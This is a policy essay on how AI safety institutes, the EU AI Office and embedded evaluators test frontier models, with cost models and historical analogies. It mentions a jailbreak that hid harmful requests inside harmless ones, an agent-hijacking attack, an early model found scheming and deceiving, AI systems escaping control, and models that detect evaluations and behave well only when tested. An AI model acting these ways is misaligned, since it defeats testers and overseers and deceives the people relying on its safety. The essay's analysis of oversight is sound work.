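ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, describes a small office in some disorder. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If each employee costs $250,000 in pay and overheads, its budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The small FAA office that oversaw Boeing's in-house certifiers had slightly more people than that.

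In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a stronger government tester for many reasons, including the hope that one federal body would replace several state ones, so OpenAI's support does not show that the centre had become respected or been captured by industry.

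Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and funding. Without published reports, outsiders would struggle to tell who was right.

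### Executive Order 14409 and the September accord

The administration has given a different agency the central role in its newest testing programme. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which called for a testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that officials had finished the framework by the deadline. AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier.

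Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process works:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the classified threshold. These become "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers to make those models available to it for up to 30 days.
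4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

Developers can decline to take part. The government may get much less time than the 30-day maximum, and these tests cover only hacking.

The Federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There is also no public definition of a covered model and no published test for becoming a trusted partner. The lack of a published test matters commercially because trusted partners get a powerful model before their competitors do.

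Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry the United States most. The Federation's proposal would keep the tests classified and bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and cannot take much outside work, so they would not depend on the developers for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the final decisions. The Federation accepts that this would add time and cost.

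In September, after more reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that, as of 8 November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also began with companies assessing themselves, but its trade association could expel them.

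### The EU AI Office

The European AI Office has much stronger powers on paper. It is part of the European Commission and applies the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

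The European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents. If these are not enough, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and either evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

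| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By consent | By consent | Can demand it for an evaluation |
| Power over a release | None | None | Can seek restrictions or withdrawal |
| Penalty for refusal | None | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Main public output | Research and some test results | Has stopped publishing reports | Guidance and a code of practice |

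The Office still has less early access to models than the table might suggest, because the Act does not require developers to submit every new model for government testing before release. Much of the Office's information comes from documents the developers write themselves, just as much of the nuclear inspectors' information about Iraq in the 1980s came from documents Iraq wrote.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they are complying with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act.

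By December 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers were four months old, too new to have produced a record of contested cases. A company can challenge a fine before the European Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers also let private organisations test their models, and in the autumn of 2026 two developers gave evaluators much more internal access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has agreements with both developers. OpenAI also chose Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study models' inner workings.

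Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the new access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
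| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | No stated right to delay METR's reports | OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can send the staff away, and METR can't punish it as a regulator can punish a bank. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so the table shows the best terms it offers.

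METR has the greater freedom at Anthropic, because employee-like access lets its staff find problems that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. OpenAI has given access to more organisations with different skills, so one may notice a problem that another misses, and losing a single evaluator would matter less. The redaction clauses are harder to compare because "narrow" and "confidential" are both open to interpretation. The most damaging finding in a report may also depend on a technical detail that the company has good reason to keep secret.

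Embedded evaluators can examine much that a short test of a finished model leaves out, including how a company trains its models and whether it follows its own safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system for this wider examination. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards.

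Brundage and colleagues set out four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The researchers recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels need methods that are not yet mature.

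Readers could use the levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves. At present, a company can advertise "external testing" whether the testers had three days with a finished model or several months with the company's staff and records.

### Cases in which testing changed something

The clearest results are repairs to safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. The American centre had received early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and it kept testing after the launch. Its staff found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought were useless to an attacker. The centre then combined the flaws with a way to hijack the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the agent's user on other websites.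 OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The British institute tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse, and later those of GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute versions that did not refuse requests, along with unpublished details of the monitoring system. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed its software, how it enforced its rules, or how it trained the filters that detect dangerous requests.

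Anthropic made a larger change after it let both governments' testers attack early versions of the filters it uses to block help with weapons. The testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful requests inside seemingly harmless ones. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had restructured the safeguard to address the underlying weakness, because patching that one attack would not have been enough.

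These accounts come mainly from the companies, which chose what to publish. They are still good evidence that the testers found flaws the companies had missed, because a developer gains little by inventing one in its own product. They provide less evidence about cases where a developer disagreed with the testers or a repair would have been expensive.

Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Anthropic released a later version that May and published Apollo's advice with it. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions and attributed much of it to a training problem they had since addressed. Anthropic might therefore have withheld the early version even without Apollo's advice.

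Outside testers had less opportunity to influence the release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model publicly available in March 2025 and later confirmed to Time that it had shared the model with the British institute only afterwards. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its promises on AI safety. Google said it was honouring its public commitments.

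## What the history implies for AI safety institutes

Google let the British institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and the visible consequence was a complaint from 60 politicians. A company that expects to lose so little has no strong reason to let testers in earlier. Other weak overseers used restraint, publicity, allies, technical knowledge and the threat of new law to give powerful actors more to lose from defiance. AI safety institutes can copy some of these methods, but they lack several of the conditions that made them work.

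Researchers have often compared AI governance with nuclear governance. Hatz reviewed 43 such works and found that an analogy can be useful even when the two fields differ, for example by showing why a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. The comparisons here with courts, factory inspectors and standards bodies are inferences from their history, except those attributed to a named work.

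### Restraint and what an institute gives up

The British and American institutes cannot stop a release, so they must concede the outcome of any dispute that a developer chooses to win, but they can choose what else to concede. In a House of Lords debate on AI and national security on 16 June 2026, a peer said that the British institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model regardless. The minister did not dispute this, but replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

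An institute that publishes its objection to a model, even without the technical details, keeps its claim to judge the next one, much as Marshall kept the Supreme Court's claim to review laws in *Marbury*. Unless the institute publishes, nobody learns there was a dispute. Some concessions are also much easier to reverse than others.

| Concession | Can the institute recover it? |
|---|---|
| Accept the release of a disputed model that runs on the developer's computers | Usually, since the developer can still repair or withdraw it |
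| Accept the release of a disputed open-weight model, which anybody can download | Not for that model, because copies will survive, but the institute can still test the next one |
| Delay publishing a finding while the developer repairs the flaw | Yes, if both sides fix the date in advance |
| Accept a shorter test or a more restricted version of the model | With difficulty, because other developers will ask for the same terms |
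| Let developers decide what it publishes | With great difficulty, because outsiders can't object to the loss of findings they never knew about |

The American centre gave up one of its most useful tools when it stopped publishing its safety reports. The British institute has mostly left outcomes for others to decide.

### How long patience can pay

Courts that held back had decades to benefit. An institute may have only a few years before models become much more dangerous or a new government closes it. In the earlier investment rule, the gains from a concession continued for ever. If they stop after T years, a concession that costs c is worth making only if

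c < gδ(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ)

Let g be the yearly gain, as before, and δ the value today of a gain of 1 next year. Suppose an institute loses 10 by not contesting a disputed release, but the resulting goodwill brings better access worth g = 4 a year. If δ = 0.9, those gains would be worth 36 today if they started next year and lasted forever.

| Assumption | Value today of later gains | Worth giving up 10? |
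|---|---|---|
| Gains last 4 years | 12.4 | Yes |
| Gains last 3 years | 9.8 | No |
| Gains last until year 4 but start only in year 3 | 5.5 | No |
| Gains last 4 years, with a 20% chance each year that access ends for good | 7.5 | No |
| Gains last 3 years but grow by half each year | 15.0 | Yes |

With these numbers, patience stops being worthwhile between a three-year and a four-year horizon. Repeated concessions shorten that horizon. A second concession a year later would bring the total loss to 19, which four years of gains could not offset. Developers may release several important models in a year, so concessions could come more often than that.

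The last row offers the strongest case for patience. If each generation of models is more dangerous than the one before, authority over later models is worth more than authority over today's, and an institute might sensibly give way now. But it should be able to name what it gets in return, such as longer tests or a written right to publish. If it has gained nothing like this after a year or two, g is probably close to zero.

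### Publicity without voters

Publicity worked in Germany because politicians needed votes, but AI developers don't face elections. If an American developer ignored a safety institute's finding, British voters who were angry about it would have to act through something else, such as their own government, their employers' software contracts or the developer's staff.

People also have to hear about the defiance. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a parliamentary committee in 2024 asked the next government to name any developer that had refused the institute access before release. Naming them would have been an easy way to raise p, the chance that others notice defiance. Without such a list, the public depends mostly on leaks and developers' own disclosures.

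Public concern grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) attributes the pressure for legislation to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and to reports of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. But people can fear AI without being loyal to an institute. The institutes have existed only since 2023, and nothing suggests that many people would defend one if they disagreed with its finding.

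Institutes can't publish everything, since a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. They could still copy the US National Transportation Safety Board by publishing the status of each serious finding, stating whether the developer has fixed the flaw, is working on it or has refused. This would show how long a flaw had been open without revealing how it works.

### Possible allies

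Large customers may be the most promising allies, because they can penalize a developer without any new law. Suppose fixing a problem that an institute found would delay a launch by two weeks and cost the developer $200 million in sales. If the developer launches without the fix, there is a 30% chance that customers learn of the ignored finding and cancel orders worth $300 million. The expected loss is $90 million, so the developer launches. If its main customers refuse to buy any model with an unresolved finding, they will almost always learn of one. At a 90% chance, the expected loss is $270 million, so the developer fixes the problem first.

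Brundage and colleagues want governments to start this process by writing audit requirements into their own purchasing rules, with the strictest rules for health and defence. They also want governments to make developers that sell to them carry explicit insurance for AI risks, and to decide on insurers' requests to exclude those risks from their policies. Insurance raised safety standards for boilers partly because insurers had to pay for explosions, and an insurer that excludes losses caused by AI has no reason to inspect a developer's models.

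Courts could also help. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a British taskforce has examined who is liable for harm caused by AI under the private law of England and Wales. A judge might treat an ignored test result as evidence of carelessness, as American judges do with ignored industry standards. But that would give developers a reason to keep institutes from finding anything. Congress barred the use of the transportation board's reports in damages lawsuits to avoid this problem. An institute may likewise have to choose between candid developers and help from the courts.

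Like the mill worker whose anonymous tip led inspectors to the children hidden in the latrines, developers' safety staff know what outside testers were not shown. But a worried employee who resigns, as the Anthropic researcher did, attracts attention once and can no longer see inside the company. People also move from government to developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA does not test models, but the institutes recruit from the same small group of people.

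The European Court of Justice relied on national courts whose orders governments could hardly refuse. Only the US government has comparable power over American developers. It used that power in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. In September it asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute. The US government can therefore do more than anyone else to help or hinder the institute's access to models.

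### What institutes know

The institutes know some things that developers don't. They found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed, and they can compare rival companies' models on the same test. Governments can also give them secret intelligence about attackers. This knowledge makes the institutes useful to developers, which raises r, the value a developer would lose by defying them.

The institutes know much less about how companies train models and use them internally. Their tests also go out of date. Two OpenAI tools beat the British institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Once a model passes the hardest test, the testers can't tell how much more it could do.

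Money limits how fast they can replace such tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, compared the institute's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide in a speech on 5 December 2026. The ratio is at least 25,000 to one, although much of the £2 trillion has nothing to do with testing models. The alkali inspectors were also few, but the works they visited did not change every few months, as AI models do.

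Private evaluators are another problem for the institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note growing competition from American nonprofits and other public bodies. If METR's staff can see more inside Anthropic than the British institute can, Anthropic loses less by disappointing the institute.

### The threat of law

Charles Francis Adams's railroad commission had no power to give orders, but the companies knew that the Massachusetts legislature could. British ministers have made a similar threat of legislation for more than two years without carrying it out.

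- In July 2024, Labour's new government said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, according to Coulter, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*.
- In October 2025, a peer asked whether the institute would get binding powers. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), left most AI to existing regulators.
- In August 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider forcing developers to submit models for testing if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.
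- On 8 September, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government opposed a ban but was exploring narrower national security measures.
- On 23 September, Narayan wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.
- In October, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and the government tabled its amendment to the cyber security bill.

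A developer reading these statements could reasonably conclude that a general law on frontier models was unlikely soon. The October amendment is more credible because it is a legal text, though an unfinished one.

The US federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The government has shown that it can restrict a model very quickly, but developers can't easily tell which findings would lead it to do so. The EU has the clearest reserve power, because its AI Office can already fine developers.

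### Where the analogy is weakest

Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international governance could focus on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. Having few companies to oversee helped the nuclear industry's institute. But most AI safety institutes oversee companies based abroad, which can withdraw a product from a small market more easily than a mill owner could move a mill.

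Belfield proposes making access to advanced AI chips conditional on accepting regulation, since very few companies make them. He thinks this could begin within single countries and later support an international agency with inspectors. An overseer could then impose a much larger penalty than bad publicity. However, the United States controls much of the chip trade, so the plan would help other countries' institutes only with American support. Belfield also expects such institutions to take "years or decades" to build, which may be too long for patience to be worthwhile.

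A government can also overrule its own institute. Judges usually have the secure tenure that Hamilton relied on, but the American centre's director lasted only days in April 2026. Governments can cut off access to the models, too. A peer told the Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Another peer replied that Washington had acted because of security flaws and had used existing law. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the episode as part of a growing pattern in which security concerns determine who gets access to new models. The British institute could not have prevented the episode by doing better work.

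The most unusual difficulty is that a model may notice it is being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 100 attempts when it thinks nobody is testing it, and it never recognises a test, testers have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 300 attempts. If it recognises 80% of the attempts as tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 45%. If it recognises and behaves well in every test, more attempts won't reveal the behaviour.

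Rost compared six oversight arrangements, from software that American courts use in sentencing to the British institute and developers' voluntary commitments. For the sentencing software, the main obstacle is a trade secret, which a court or legislature could order the company to reveal. For the most capable models, Rost argues, disclosure would not solve the problem, because even full access to a model and its training records does not show how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. This pattern is a hypothesis, since one person made all the ratings and the arrangements for the most capable models also have some of the weakest rules, which could explain the result.

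Factory inspectors faced a milder version of this problem, because owners behaved differently during visits. The inspectors got around it with tips from workers and a law that made violations visible to anyone who walked in. An institute might similarly examine records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, when there is no test to detect. That would require developers to give government testers much of the internal access they have begun to give private evaluators.

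### The business secretary's argument

The day after Metreweli called for independent testing of models before release, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making such testing a legal duty. He told the BBC that a law would be counterproductive if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". The most advanced models come from the United States and, after a delay, China, so he argued that no single country could solve the problem by legislating. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin reports that he also said having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules.

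The argument has some force. British companies mostly rent advanced AI from abroad, and they need it for defence as well as for profit. Smith points out that researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. A country without such tools would have to wait for others to find its weaknesses.

According to Constantin, Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with cars and medicines they don't make. Whether it would work for AI depends on how much developers want British customers, and Britain is a much smaller market than the EU.

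The best evidence comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It partly supports Reynolds, since regulation appeared to be the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in Britain and the EU. But the main obstacle was data protection law, especially on training models with personal data, and there was no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. No model that ranked highest at the time was delayed in Britain. In the EU, the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, arrived 71 days late, though software developers there could use the model immediately.

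These figures can't settle the argument because they end before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. If developers start delaying models in Europe now, Reynolds will have a much stronger case. The researchers also suggest that American national security policy may already be a greater barrier than regulation. Later in 2026, the White House interrupted British testing, which supports their suggestion because Britain had no frontier AI law that could have provoked the interruption.

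Reynolds's argument seems stronger against a power to block models than against a duty to submit them for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already give the institute early access, so a legal duty to continue would change little for them. A power to delay a launch for months would be a much greater burden, and a company might respond by launching everywhere except Britain. Reynolds did not make this distinction. When asked about compulsory testing, he said the same problem of access applied, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*.

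### Four strategies

Supporters of voluntary access say it works because developers trust the institute. The minister in the June debate told the Lords the institute was "very well respected by developers" and that this was why it saw models early. Narayan called this access "really, really unique", and Sandle reported in August 2026 that he valued it for the insight it gave into frontier development. The best objection is that access alone does not stop dangerous activity. The June debate concerned a case in which the institute reportedly found serious weaknesses and the developer launched anyway. Nuclear inspectors also kept their access to Iraq in the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme.

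Others want to legislate now. A Substack essay, oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models. It proposes compulsory testing before release, based on principles that most frontier developers accepted voluntarily at a summit in Seoul. Many states made the boiler code binding in much the same way, after manufacturers knew how to follow it. A parliamentary human rights committee has called for a single independent AI body created by law, and the peer in the June debate wanted the institute to be able to delay or prevent launches. The main objection, besides the risk to access, is that a British ban would keep a dangerous model from British customers but not from a hacker abroad attacking them.

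A third group would separate testing from regulation, so that developers can speak freely to the testers while another body issues orders. Britain's present arrangement is close to this. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* instead proposes giving the institute its own regulatory powers. Separation has a good precedent in the US National Transportation Safety Board, but developers may not trust it. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials fear the institute could lose its early access if any new regulator is created. A separate regulator can also fail to order what the testers recommend, as happened with the DC-10's cargo door. Requiring a public response to each of the institute's findings would reduce this risk.

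Brundage and colleagues propose building up private auditing so that oversight does not depend on governments having enough experts. An auditor's conclusions would expire when the model changed. A new body, modelled on the American board that oversees company auditors, would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. To address this, they propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and research into other ways to pay auditors. These proposals would deal with the auditors' motives, but not necessarily with the choice of what to measure, which was where Responsible Care's outside certification was weak.

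Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute could help set the requirements for auditors of AI used in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them. Ministers would need to widen the institute's mandate. But companies that wanted government contracts would have to follow its standards even if American developers or the White House cut off its access to new models.
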